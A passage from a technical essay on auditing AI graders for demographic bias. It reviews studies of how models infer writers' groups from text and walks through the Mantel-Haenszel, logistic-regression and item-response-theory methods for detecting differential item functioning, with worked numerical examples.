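Heart ultrasound gave a different result. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained models that predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, including videos from other institutions. The models predicted race much less accurately, and those predictions did not carry over well to other institutions. They appeared to infer race from other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data. If the Black patients in a hospital's records happen to be younger, for example, a model that can predict age can partly guess race. The same model may fail at a hospital with a different mix of patients, so a measurement of redundant encoding, like a DIF result, may hold for only one population.

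Clinical notes are closer to what a grader reads. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam and colleagues, 2022) used notes on patients in Boston and New York. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, models distinguished Black from white patients with an AUROC of up to 0.83, which corresponds to about 75% correct guesses under the same assumptions. More than 40 physicians could not tell patients' race from the same notes. An auditor who reads a sample of inputs and sees nothing that identifies a group has therefore learned very little about whether a model could identify it.

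People can also misjudge which inputs reveal race. The ZIP code is the usual example of a stand-in for race in American lending. But Gillis (2021), in *The Input Fallacy*, found in data on Boston mortgage applications that the traditional inputs for pricing credit predicted race better than ZIP codes did, again according to Cheng and colleagues. A lender who deleted only the ZIP code would therefore have kept the better predictors. This does not contradict the result for patient records, where the location was a much smaller area than a ZIP code and was combined with a name.

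### What text reveals about its writer

Even simple models can predict something about people from short pieces of writing. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted more than a million Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained basic classifiers to predict what the writers had said about themselves elsewhere on the site. They compared each classifier with always guessing the most common group, using the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over groups. The classifiers scored 0.25 higher for both gender and being American, and 0.24 higher for being under 25. The gains for personality traits were somewhat smaller, at 0.20 to 0.23.

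These gains are smaller than they look. If half the comments are by women, always guessing "man" gives a macro F1 of 0.33 and tossing a coin gives 0.50, so a gain of 0.25 over always guessing "man" gives about 0.58. The results also cover only combinations of forum and trait that an earlier search had picked out as promising. And some commenters state the trait outright, such as one in a finance forum who mentions being a single man.

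Student essays are a more relevant test. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about 5,600 essays by American students aged roughly 11 to 18. They asked it to guess whether each writer was male or female and whether they were a native English speaker, and allowed it to answer "uncertain". GPT-4o guessed the gender of only 8% of writers and was right for 92% of those. If it had guessed the rest at random, it would have been right about 53% of the time overall.

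GPT-4o guessed the language background of almost every writer, with an average accuracy of 82%. Always guessing "native" would have been more accurate, because native speakers wrote 90% of the essays. GPT-4o may still have detected some signs of language background. For example, a model that caught four-fifths of the non-native writers and wrongly flagged a sixth of the native ones would be right 83% of the time, and about a third of the writers it flagged would be non-native, compared with a tenth of all writers. Accuracy alone cannot show whether GPT-4o was detecting such signs.

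Newer models may be better at inferring group from the other inputs, but they can also be confidently wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. She chose the answers because they went against stereotype. The youngest writer was the most formal, and the oldest wrote about ice hockey. Random guessing would match each answer to the right writer a third of the time.

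| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

When the models had to estimate ages without a list to choose from, even Claude Fable 5 got the 17-year-old's age right (within three years, or inside the range it gave) only 26% of the time. Three answers on one topic are too few to show how often models misjudge writers in general, but the errors followed a pattern. The three weakest models attributed the teenager's formal answer to an adult in 81% to 90% of trials. A grader that reacted to inferred age would treat this student as an adult, so an audit that sorted students by their real ages would miss part of the effect.

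### Why text may reveal more than a table

A table of records has a fixed number of fields, chosen by whoever collected the data, and many of them overlap. Diagnoses, procedures and doctor's visits all partly reflect how ill a patient is, which limits how much each new field adds, as in the correlated column of the first table. A page of writing involves hundreds of choices of word, spelling, punctuation, sentence length and example. Some of these overlap, but others can point in different directions, and a language model is good at combining them. Writers also volunteer facts about themselves that no form has a field for.

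How much the other inputs reveal about a writer's group depends on the task category. A computation answer reveals almost nothing, a two-sentence explanation of why sound does not travel through space reveals a little, and a personal essay reveals a great deal. A grader may therefore be able to infer group much better in one category of a test than in another, even when the students are the same. A CV may reveal more than any of these, since it usually combines free text with a name and an address.

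The evidence for this argument is indirect, since none of these studies compared records and writing from the same people on the same measure. The weak result for gender in student essays also suggests that school writing on a set topic can reveal little about a writer's group, at least to GPT-4o.

### Predicting the group and using it

An evaluator cannot treat equally good people from two groups differently unless its inputs reveal something about group. Suppose a recruitment site shortlists 60% of reference candidates and 50% of equally good focal candidates. If the groups are the same size, guessing "reference" for each shortlisted candidate and "focal" for each of the others would be right 55% of the time. The inputs must therefore make it possible to guess group with at least 55% accuracy. In general, if the best possible guess from the inputs is right with probability a, the gap in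 success rates cannot exceed 2a − 1. At 62% accuracy the limit is 24 percentage points, and at 84% it is 68.

A system can therefore be biased even if its other inputs only weakly predict group. The invented recruitment site can produce its ten-point penalty at every level of leadership with inputs that identify the group only 55% of the time, and a single yes/no feature from the start of this section would provide that. The studies above measured accuracy across everyone, but the relevant accuracy is among equally good candidates. The two may differ for essays, because some of what marks a writer as non-native may be weaker writing, which a test of writing is supposed to measure.

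Strong predictability does not prove that a system is biased either. A physics grader might be able to infer a student's first language from every answer and still give marks only for the physics. According to Yang and colleagues, *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) found that the internal states of a model trained to score essays contained information about the writers' demographic groups. The final score may or may not depend on that information.

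Yang and colleagues came closer to the question by having GPT-4o score the same essays in separate sessions. Across all the essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. The pattern was statistically significant for three of the six essay topics and significantly reversed for a fourth. There was no such pattern overall for gender. The correlation could mean that GPT-4o marked some writers differently because it recognised them as non-native. It could also arise because the essays with the most obvious signs of a second language would be the easiest to identify and might also be the hardest to score, even for a model that took no account of first language.

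Separating them takes an experiment that changes the information about group that the model receives or infers, while keeping the quality of the work the same. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) describes one way to do this inside the model. The researchers located neurons that respond to cues about race and ethnicity, changed their activity, and examined the effect on the model's output in tasks involving toxic language and clinical narratives. They concluded that the information is spread widely through the model, so adjusting a few neurons cannot fully explain or control biased behaviour. None of the studies above ran this kind of experiment on a grader or a recommender.

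## The Mantel-Haenszel test, step by step

Any auditor with a grader's results can compare people from two groups who did equally well on some other measure, even though few auditors can alter the grader's neurons. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Holland and Thayer applied to test questions, makes this comparison with a few sums. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same formula for job tests in which candidates work with an AI assistant, and proposes comparing candidates by language background, field of work and earlier access to AI tools.

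In the invented example used throughout this section, an AI grader passes or fails 1,000 students on a "written explanation" item. In the reference group, 400 of 600 students pass (66.7%), compared with 150 of 400 in the focal group (37.5%). The raw gap is 29.2 percentage points, and the auditor wants to know how much of it is impact.

### Matching the students

The auditor starts by choosing the matching variable. On an exam this is usually the total score, though a total produced by the same AI grader may contain the bias being audited. The auditor then sorts everyone into strata, which are bands of similar scores. Three bands are enough to show the arithmetic.

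| Stratum | Reference passes | Focal passes | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 of 100 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 15.0 | 2 |
| Middle | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 140 (42.9%) | 17.1 | 2 |
| High | 240 of 300 (80%) | 40 of 60 (66.7%) | 13.3 | 2 |

The total score normally includes the item under test. Although this looks circular, leaving the item out can make a sound item appear to have DIF. For example, if a test has only two items, equally difficult and equally good at separating strong students from weak ones, half of the students with exactly one right answer will have got item 1 right, however able they are. Two groups matched on the total will therefore do equally well on item 1. If the groups are matched on item 2 alone, the students from the stronger group who got item 2 right will tend to be abler than those from the other group, so a larger share of them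 will also get item 1 right, which will look like DIF.

Matching students on total score is exact only under the Rasch model, in which all items separate strong and weak students equally well. Wallin and Huang point out that when items differ in how well they do this, the total score no longer contains all the information about ability, and impact can affect the comparison.

### Pooling the odds ratios

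Each stratum k has a two-by-two table of group against result. A_k and B_k are the reference group's passes and fails, C_k and D_k are the focal group's, and N_k is the number of students in the stratum. In the low stratum, A = 40, B = 60, C = 50, D = 150 and N = 300. The reference group's odds of passing are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and the focal group's are 50 to 150, or 0.33, so the odds ratio is 2. The odds ratio is also 2 in the other two strata.

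Real strata never agree so neatly, and the procedure combines them into one estimate:

α = Σ(A_k D_k / N_k) ÷ Σ(B_k C_k / N_k)

In the example, this is (20 + 28.2 + 13.3) ÷ (10 + 14.1 + 6.7) = 61.6 ÷ 30.8 = 2. The result is a weighted average of the stratum odds ratios, with weights B_k C_k / N_k, so small strata count for little. A stratum that contains only one of the groups adds nothing to either sum. Without matching, the odds ratio would be 3.33, because the raw comparison also includes the difference in ability.

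In the high stratum, an odds ratio of 2 corresponds to pass rates of 80% for reference students and 66.7% for the other group, so it does not mean that reference students are twice as likely to pass.

### Testing for chance

Even a fair grader would produce an odds ratio slightly above or below 1, because groups of students vary. The Mantel-Haenszel test asks how many reference students would pass if group made no difference within a stratum. That expected number is

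E_k = (A_k + B_k)(A_k + C_k) / N_k

In the low stratum, 90 of 300 students passed, so 30 of the 100 reference students would be expected to pass, and 40 did. Over the three strata the expected total is 369.2 and the actual total is 400, an excess of 30.8. The test compares this excess with its variance:

χ² = (|Σ(A_k − E_k)| − ½)² ÷ ΣV_k

V_k = (A_k + B_k)(C_k + D_k)(A_k + C_k)(B_k + D_k) / (N_k²(N_k − 1))

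The half corrects for the fact that students come in whole numbers. The three variances sum to 43.3, so χ² = 30.3² ÷ 43.3 = 21.2. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would give a value of 21.2 or more about four times in a million.

### The ETS scale

Odds ratios are awkward to read because an advantage for one group runs from 1 to infinity, while the same advantage for the other is squeezed between 0 and 1. ETS therefore takes the logarithm and rescales it:

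MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln α

In the example, −2.35 × 0.693 = −1.63. Because of the minus sign, a negative value means the item is harder for the focal group. If the focal group had the same advantage instead, α would be 0.5 and the result would be +1.63. The factor 2.35 is approximately 4/1.7, where 4 is the standard deviation of ETS's item difficulty scale and 1.7 is the usual factor for converting between log-odds and a normal curve.

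The standard error is about 0.35, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −2.32 to −0.94. The data are compatible with anything from slight to very large DIF, even though 1,000 students took the item.

### Standardization

A log-odds figure does not tell a teacher how many students are affected. To describe DIF, according to Dorans and Holland, ETS uses a simpler method called standardization. Standardization takes the gap in success rates in each stratum and averages the gaps, usually weighting each one by the number of focal students in the stratum:

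(200 × 15.0 + 140 × 17.1 + 60 × 13.3) ÷ 400 = 15.5 points

At the reference group's rates, 80 + 84 + 48 = 212 focal students would have passed, instead of 150. So 62 students, 15.5% of the group, failed an item that equally strong reference students would have passed. The remaining 13.7 points of the raw gap are impact, which comes from the focal group having more students in the lower strata. The index is negative by convention when the focal group does worse, so here it is −15.5 points.

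The choice of weights changes the average gap slightly. It is 14.9 points when strata are weighted by the reference group's numbers and 15.1 when they are weighted by everybody's. The difference would be larger in data where the gap varies a lot between strata. Focal weights have the advantage of describing the people whose treatment the auditor is checking.

### The A, B and C classes

ETS sorts items into three classes so that reviewers spend their time on DIF that is both real and large enough to matter. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) uses the same classes for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test of school students. NCES's *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria* gives these rules:

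| Class | Rule for MH D-DIF, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|
| A | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B | Everything between A and C |
| C | Above 1.5, and significantly greater than 1 |

If a reference student has a 50% chance of success, an equally able focal student has a chance of about 40% at a value of 1, about 35% at 1.5, and 33% at the example's 1.63.

The example is certainly not in class A, and it is large enough to meet the first half of the rule for C. Its value is 0.63 above 1, or 1.8 standard errors, and whether that is significant depends on the test. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.64 standard errors, so the item is a C. In the manual for Winsteps, a program for Rasch analysis, the rule is taken to be two-sided. Under the approximation in Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, the value has to exceed 1 by two standard errors, so the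 threshold here is 1.70 and the item is a B.

The difference matters because, as Briggs describes the classes, test developers can use B items with caution but should not use C items unless content experts can justify them. Briggs classifies by size alone, which would also make the example a C. An auditor who reports a class should therefore name the rule used, and preferably also report the estimate and its standard error.

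Even with a fixed rule, the item's class is uncertain. If its true MH D-DIF were exactly −1.63, the one-sided rule would label it C only about 56% of the time with 1,000 students divided as in the example, and about 77% of the time with 4,000. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the C rule often misses DIF even in large samples.

### Ordered scores

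Many graders award 0, 1 or 2 points, or marks from 1 to 6, and turning these into pass or fail throws information away. The ordered version of standardization compares average scores instead of success rates. Suppose the same grader gave up to 4 points, and the averages for reference and focal students were 1.6 and 1.2 in the low stratum, 2.4 and 2.1 in the middle, and 3.2 and 2.9 in the high. With focal weights, the standardized mean difference is

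(200 × 0.4 + 140 × 0.3 + 60 × 0.3) ÷ 400 = 0.35 points

against the focal group. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the scores makes items with different numbers of points comparable.

Mantel published a significance test for ordered scores in 1963. NCES's *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* describes how NAEP uses it for items with more than two score categories. The test needs a reasonable number of items to match on. Some NAEP writing booklets contain only two items, each with six score categories, and NCES considers that too little information for the test to work well. For those booklets, it uses the standardized mean difference as a descriptive measure, without a significance test. AI essay graders will often have the same problem, with only one or two long answers from each student.

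We need a standard error to tell whether 0.35 points is more than noise. *Evaluation of the Magnitude of Differential Item Functioning in Polytomous Items*, a 1994 ETS report, considers two standard error formulas for the same kind of summary index.

### Differences that cross and cancel

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure estimates one odds ratio for all strata. If the true ratio changes with ability, as in non-uniform DIF, the estimate is an average that may not match the true ratio at any ability level. Changing only the focal group's results in the example can illustrate this.

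| Stratum | Reference passes | Focal passes | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 of 100 (40%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 0.55 |
| Middle | 120 of 200 (60%) | 84 of 140 (60%) | 1.00 |
| High | 240 of 300 (80%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 2.67 |

Both sums in the formula now equal 47.8, so α is exactly 1, MH D-DIF is 0 and the item goes into class A. But the strongest focal students are 20 points behind equally strong reference students. Standardization also hides this gap, because it puts the focal group 4.5 points ahead overall. A grader that rewards a polished style only in otherwise excellent answers could produce a gap like the one in the high stratum.

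Logistic regression can catch this. It models the log-odds of success as

β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group + β₃ × score × group

where group is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group. The auditor fits three models: one with the score only, one that adds the group, and one that also adds the group-by-score term. A significant improvement from the first to the second is evidence of uniform DIF, and from the second to the third, of non-uniform DIF.

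If the model has a separate intercept for each stratum instead of a single slope for the score, the original example gives β₂ = −0.69 (−ln 2) and β₃ = 0. Multiplying β₂ by 2.35 gives −1.63 again. In the crossing example, β₃ is about −0.8 for each step up in stratum, roughly four times its standard error, so the test detects what the Mantel-Haenszel procedure missed completely.

Briggs ran these models on one question from his 31-item maths test. On that question, 27.8% of males and 16.4% of females answered correctly. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure gave −1.45, close to the top of class B. In the logistic regression, the group term was highly significant (p = 0.00002) and the group-by-score term was not (p = 0.96). The DIF on that question therefore appears to be uniform, so the single odds ratio summarizes it fairly.

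Auditors who prefer two-by-two tables can also use the Breslow-Day trend test, which checks whether the odds ratio rises or falls steadily across the strata. Penfield (2003), in *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*, combined the results of this test and the Mantel-Haenszel test in a simulation and found good power and few false alarms across a variety of conditions.

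Non-uniform DIF is harder to find than uniform DIF, whatever the method. In *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) simulated tests with known DIF, many with small samples. Logistic regression missed 24% of the items with uniform DIF and 47% of those with non-uniform DIF.

### Matching too coarsely

Wide strata group people with different levels of understanding. The invented grading item with no DIF had three levels, at which 30%, 60% and 90% of both groups got full marks. If an auditor merges the low and middle levels, the merged stratum contains 400 reference students, most of them from the middle level, and 900 focal students, most of them from the low one. Their success rates are 52.5% and 40%. The merging alone raises the pooled odds ratio from 1 to 1.57 and makes the difference highly significant.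 MH D-DIF becomes −1.07, which puts the item in class B.

This error always works against the group with the lower average ability, so it looks like the bias an auditor expects to find. Giving every possible score its own stratum avoids the error, but with few students many strata will contain only one group, and those students drop out of the calculation. Briggs divided 1,500 students into ten bands of 99 to 194. An auditor can check for the error by repeating the analysis with more and fewer bands. If MH D-DIF moves steadily towards zero as the bands get narrower, some of the apparent DIF is impact. Logistic regression avoids bands by using the score itself, but it assumes that the log-odds rise linearly with the score.

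### Purifying the matching score

The matching score can include items with DIF. Suppose 8 items on a 40-item test each lower a focal student's chance of success by 0.15. Her total will be 1.2 points too low on average, so the procedure will compare her with weaker reference students. She will outperform them on the 32 sound items, so those items will seem to favour the focal group, and the bias in the 8 faulty items will look smaller than it is.

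Purification, or refinement, is the usual remedy. The auditor tests every item using the full total, removes the flagged items from the total, and retests every item with the shorter score. When retesting a removed item, the auditor adds it back to the score for that test only, for the reason the two-item example showed. Some programs repeat the cycle until the same items are flagged twice in a row.

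Zwick reports that refinement improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction and can reduce it when the DIF is balanced. If 4 items favour each group, for example, the totals are already about right, and dropping those 8 items only makes the score less reliable. *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures* (Zwick, Ye and Isham, 2013) also challenges the common assumption that refinement always makes the results more accurate. Zwick advises refining when the auditor doesn't know the pattern of DIF.

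Wallin and Huang add the stricter condition that purification works only if the items left in the score are free of DIF. If most of the items are biased, the first pass may flag unbiased items and keep biased ones.

### Small groups and very large ones

Dividing every number in the original example by ten leaves 60 reference students and 40 focal students. The odds ratio is still 2 and MH D-DIF is still −1.63, but the standard error grows from 0.35 to 1.11. The χ² falls to 1.5, which is not significant, so the item drops from class C to class A. An item can therefore be rated A because the sample was too small to detect a difference between the groups.

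The same loss occurs in real data. *DIF detection*, a note on work by Schulz and colleagues in 1989, reports that the Mantel-Haenszel test found DIF between males and females with 1,000 people in each group. When the researchers randomly cut the groups to 100, the test no longer detected it, but a test based on the Rasch model still did.

The size of the smaller group matters most. A stratum's contribution to the evidence is roughly proportional to the number of reference members times the number of focal members, divided by their total. In a stratum of 1,000 people, that is 250 if the groups are equal but only 47.5 if they split 950 to 50. For NAEP, NCES uses a guideline of at least 700 students in the larger group and 300 in the smaller. Zwick thought ETS could probably relax its own minimums if it improved its flagging rules.

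Data from the other items can improve an estimate based on a small sample. Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (1997), in *An Investigation of the Validity of an Empirical Bayes Approach*, assume that the true DIF of items follows a normal distribution and combine that distribution with each item's own estimate. If the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the example's −1.63 shrinks to −1.21 with 1,000 students and to −0.37 with 100. With 1,000 students, there is a 59% chance that the item's true DIF is between 1 and 1.5 against the focal group, a 17% chance that it is larger, and a 24% chance that it is smaller. These probabilities give a reviewer more information than a letter does. The method also assumes that the item resembles the others, which may be wrong for a new kind of task.

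Significant DIF estimates from small samples are also exaggerated. With a standard error of 1.11, an estimate must exceed 2.17 in either direction to be significant, so every false alarm looks large. In the simulation by Cichrová and colleagues, about 4% of sound items in samples of 200 or fewer were both significant and "large" by size alone. With 1,000 students, requiring a size of at least 1 as well as significance cuts the false alarm rate for a sound item in the example from 5% to about 0.4%.

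False alarms remain a problem where only slight DIF matters. Lin and Steedle warn that when about 5% of a test's items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be errors, and raising the threshold would also remove some of the correct ones.

In very large samples, by contrast, almost any difference is significant. Cichrová and colleagues analysed a 2022 survey in which 180,553 adolescents reported how often they had eight complaints, such as headaches or trouble sleeping. They compared 15-year-olds with 11-year-olds who had similar total scores. Six of the eight questions had statistically significant DIF, including the one about backache, whose value on the ETS scale was only 0.66. In a sample that large, with strata like those of the example, an item could reach significance with a gap of half a percentage point. An online grader may mark millions of answers, so an auditor who reports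 only the p-values will report even tiny differences as bias.

The matching score causes some of these flags. In the simulated tests, 5% or 10% of the items had DIF. With samples of 10,000 and the largest DIF in those items, 44% of the items without DIF also tested as significant, all with negligible effect sizes.

### Common guidelines for effect size

Size classes protect against trivial flags only if the measures of size agree, and sometimes they do not. The survey question about trouble sleeping had a Mantel-Haenszel value of 1.66, which is large. Its standardized difference, weighted by the counts of all respondents, was 7.8 points, which is moderate under the usual cut-offs. Its ΔR², the improvement in a logistic regression's fit (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the model includes the group, was 0.015, which is negligible.

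Cichrová and colleagues propose new cut-offs to make the measures agree. They simulated 1,008 combinations of sample size, test length and type of DIF, 1,000 times each. They kept the Mantel-Haenszel cut-offs of 1 and 1.5 because that measure clearly separated different sizes of DIF and hardly depended on sample size. They then found the corresponding values for the other measures. The table applies the old and new cut-offs for uniform DIF to the worked example.

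| Measure | Worked example | Old limits for moderate and large | New limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MH D-DIF, ignoring sign | 1.63 | 1 and 1.5 | 1 and 1.5 |
| Standardized difference, weighted by everybody | 0.151 | 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.084 and 0.116 |
| ΔR² | 0.024 | 0.035 and 0.070 | 0.010 and 0.021 |
| Area between the item response curves, adjusted for slope | 0.69 | None | 0.426 and 0.638 |

The DIF in the example would have counted as negligible under the old ΔR² limits, even though 62 of the 400 focal students failed because of it. Under the new limits, it is large on every measure. This form of the area measure is new. For uniform DIF, it equals the gap in log-odds between the groups, so its limits are 1/2.35 and 1.5/2.35.

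In the simulation, the new limits raised the share of items that ΔR² put in the right class from 27% to 63%, close to the Mantel-Haenszel measure's 59%. For non-uniform DIF, where the new ΔR² limits are only 0.002 and 0.008, the share rose from 9% to 42%. But the right class was defined by the area limits, which Cichrová and colleagues had derived from the Mantel-Haenszel ones, so the results show that the measures now agree better with a long-standing convention. They give no independent reason to start worrying at 1.5 instead of, say, 1.2.

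The measures also still disagree under the new limits about the question on trouble sleeping, where the effect is large by the Mantel-Haenszel measure, moderate by ΔR² and negligible by the standardized difference. The proposal covers only two groups and items with two possible results, so it does not yet help with a grader that awards 0, 1 or 2 points.

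## Item response theory tests and the need for a common scale

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure uses a test score as a stand-in for ability. Item response theory instead treats ability as unknown and estimates it together with the properties of every item. This gives the auditor an equation for each item's response curve. A DIF test then checks whether the two groups need different equations.

### Group terms in the curve

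In the two-parameter logistic model, a reference-group member with ability θ has log-odds of success of

aθ + d

The slope a, also called discrimination, sets how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. The intercept d is the log-odds of success for someone with an ability of 0, so a higher d means an easier item. The item's difficulty, b = −d/a, is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. If a = 1.2 and d = 0.6, the difficulty is −0.5, and the chance of success is 65% at an ability of 0 and 86% at an ability of 1.

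Wallin and Huang give the focal group two extra terms:

(a + γ)θ + d + δ

The gap in log-odds between equally able members of the two groups is therefore δ + γθ. DIF is uniform if γ = 0 and non-uniform otherwise. Briggs's first plot, where the focal group had a 28% chance of success and the reference group 50%, fits a = 1.2, d = 0, γ = 0 and δ = −0.95. The second plot, where the curves cross, fits a = 1.5, γ = −0.9 and d = δ = 0.

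Under non-uniform DIF, the two groups' curves cross at θ = −δ/γ, which can be an ability that few people have. With δ = −0.3 and γ = −0.1, they cross at an ability of −3. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution, only about one person in 700 is below that, so in practice the focal group is behind at every ability level.

For a grader that awards 0, 1 or 2 points, the model needs one equation for the probability of getting at least 1 point and another for the probability of getting 2. The equations share a slope but have separate intercepts, and each can have its own δ. A grader that awards the first point fairly but gives the focal group full marks too rarely would have DIF only in the second equation.

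Nobody observes θ directly. The usual software assumes that abilities in each group follow a bell curve and looks for the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. It sets the reference group's mean to 0 and standard deviation to 1, which defines the units, and estimates the focal group's mean and spread. The difference in means is called the impact. To put both groups on the same scale, the auditor chooses some items, called anchors, and assumes that they work alike for all groups. The tests below all depend on that assumption or one like it.

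### What the tests compare

A likelihood-ratio test fits the model twice, first with the tested item's slope and intercept forced to be the same in both groups, then with both free to differ. Each fit has a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to all the observed answers. If the log-likelihoods are −10,412.0 for the first fit and −10,407.2 for the second, twice the difference is 9.6. Because the second fit has two extra parameters, chance alone would give a value above 5.99 in 5% of tests and 9.6 or more in 0.8%, so the item has significant DIF.

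A third fit, in which only the intercept can differ, shows whether the DIF is uniform. If its log-likelihood is −10,408.0, freeing the intercept accounts for 8.0 of the 9.6, and freeing the slope adds only 1.6, which is not significant, so the DIF appears to be uniform. Testing 20 items against a fixed set of anchors takes one fit in which all 20 can differ between groups and one more for each item.

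A Wald test needs only the less restricted fit. It divides the estimated difference between the groups by its standard error. In Lord's version, the auditor can fit the model to each group separately and compare the item's difficulties:

z = (b_focal − b_reference) ÷ √(SE²_focal + SE²_reference)

Difficulties of 0.75 and 0.30 with standard errors of 0.16 and 0.12 give z = 0.45 ÷ 0.20 = 2.25, which is significant at the 5% level. The test can also compare slopes, or both parameters at once.

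If the software fits each group separately and sets each group's mean ability to 0, it hides any impact. Suppose a sound item has a difficulty of 0.5 and the focal group's true mean is −0.5. In the focal group's own units the item's difficulty is 1.0, so it looks harder for them, and so does every other item. The auditor has to link the two scales before comparing anything. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) uses this approach to check a new concept test for DIF by gender and race. The difference in linked difficulties measures uniform DIF and also converts to the ETS scale.

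Unlike a Wald test, a score test fits only the model with equal parameters, then calculates whether letting them differ would improve the fit.

Residual-based tests avoid fitting a separate curve for each group. *A Residual-Based Differential Item Functioning Detection Framework in Item Response Theory* (Lim, Choe and Han, 2022) fits one model to everybody and uses each person's estimated ability to predict their chance of success. A person's residual is the actual result, 1 or 0, minus that chance. The first statistic is the focal group's average residual minus the reference group's, and it mainly detects uniform DIF. The second does the same with squared residuals and mainly detects non-uniform DIF. If focal students do better than expected at low ability and worse at high ability, their residuals can average out to zero, but their squared residuals are larger because their results are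 less predictable. A third statistic combines the two.

A guide to the irtQ software, also titled *DIF detection*, applies these tests to simulated answers from 1,000 people in each group to 40 items, six of which had DIF. Two of the six were harder for the focal group, two had half the slope and two had both differences. The combined test flagged five of the six and none of the 34 items without DIF. On the first item, the focal group's success rate relative to expectation was 10.6 percentage points below the reference group's. The item the test missed was simulated to be equally biased, with a difficulty 0.5 higher for the focal group. But the results suggest it was so hard that nearly everyone was guessing, and making such an item harder changes success rates very little.

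### Why the answers cannot fix the scale

Ability has no natural zero. Suppose we add a constant c to the ability of every focal-group member and subtract a × c from the focal group's intercept on every item. The log-odds become

a(θ + c) + d + δ − ac = aθ + d + δ

which is what they were before. Every possible set of answers is exactly as probable as it was, so no amount of data can show which version is true. The first version might describe a focal group that is less able, and the second a focal group that is equally able and faces harder items. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, note that if the slopes are the same for both groups, this shift is the only ambiguity in a test with three or more items.

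Anchors remove the ambiguity by ruling out every shift except one, so a bad anchor selects the wrong shift. Wallin and Huang give an example of five items, each with a slope of 1. The true values of δ are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so the first three items are unbiased and the last two are easier for focal-group members than for equally able reference-group members. The table shows these values and two other descriptions of the same data.

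| How the auditor fixes the scale | Items 1–3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Change in focal group's mean ability | Sum of the sizes of the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1–3 are anchors (true) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Item 5 is the anchor | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 | 2.60 |
| The shifts must add up to zero | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 | +0.28 | 1.68 |

When item 5, the most biased item, is the anchor, it looks sound by construction. The three sound items then seem biased against the focal group by 0.8, or 1.88 on the ETS scale, which is large enough for class C. The focal group also appears more able than it is. All three rows fit the data equally well, so the auditor cannot use goodness of fit to choose between them. Using several anchors gives some protection. If they include both sound and biased items, no single shift can bring them all to zero, and the poorer fit would be a warning.

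Suppose two groups are equally able, all the slopes are 1, and an AI grader lowers the focal group's log-odds of full marks by 0.5 on every item in every task category. On an item of average difficulty, an average reference student has a 50% chance of full marks and an equally able focal student has 38%. But a fair grader would produce exactly the same data if the focal group were 0.5 less able. An auditor who fits the model with any of the items as anchors will therefore find that δ is 0 for every item and flag none. The auditor will conclude that the grader is fair and that the focal group is weaker, with its average member at the 31st percentile of the reference group.

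If the slopes vary, a faint trace of the bias remains. For items with slopes of 0.8 and 1.2, the best single shift leaves apparent DIF of about −0.1 and +0.1. Both have a magnitude of about 0.24 on the ETS scale, far below the threshold of 1 for class B.

Slopes have a similar ambiguity. If a grader's marks rise only half as steeply with understanding for the focal group as for the reference group, in every category, the data look the same as those from a fair grader and a focal group whose abilities are half as spread out. Such a grader would mark the strongest focal students too low and the weakest too high, and the tests would again detect no bias.

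Mantel-Haenszel has the same weakness. *Item Response Theory* (2021) points out that when the procedure tests one item, it implicitly assumes that all the others are free of DIF.

Only information from outside the grader's scores can tell these explanations apart. Suppose the same test also has ten multiple-choice questions marked with a fixed answer key. With those as anchors, the two groups' estimated abilities would be equal, and the −0.5 would appear on every item that the AI marked. This assumes that the multiple-choice questions measure the same construct and have no DIF themselves. An auditor comparing boys and girls could not take that for granted, because Shear found that American boys do relatively better on multiple choice.

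### Choosing a scale without known anchors

Auditors rarely know in advance which items are free of DIF, so several methods try to find a common scale from the data. Each method must assume something about the pattern of DIF.

The oldest approach selects anchors empirically. The auditor might start with all the items and drop the ones that look biased, as in purification, or start with a few items that look sound and add more one by one. The starting set matters because each round of tests compares the items on a scale set by the current anchors. Even when the set of anchors stops changing, it may still include biased items. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2024) reports that two-stage purification stops controlling false alarms when about a quarter or more of the items are biased in the same direction. The later tests also assume the anchors were known in advance,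 so the p-values don't account for the chance that the selection was wrong.

#### Sparsity

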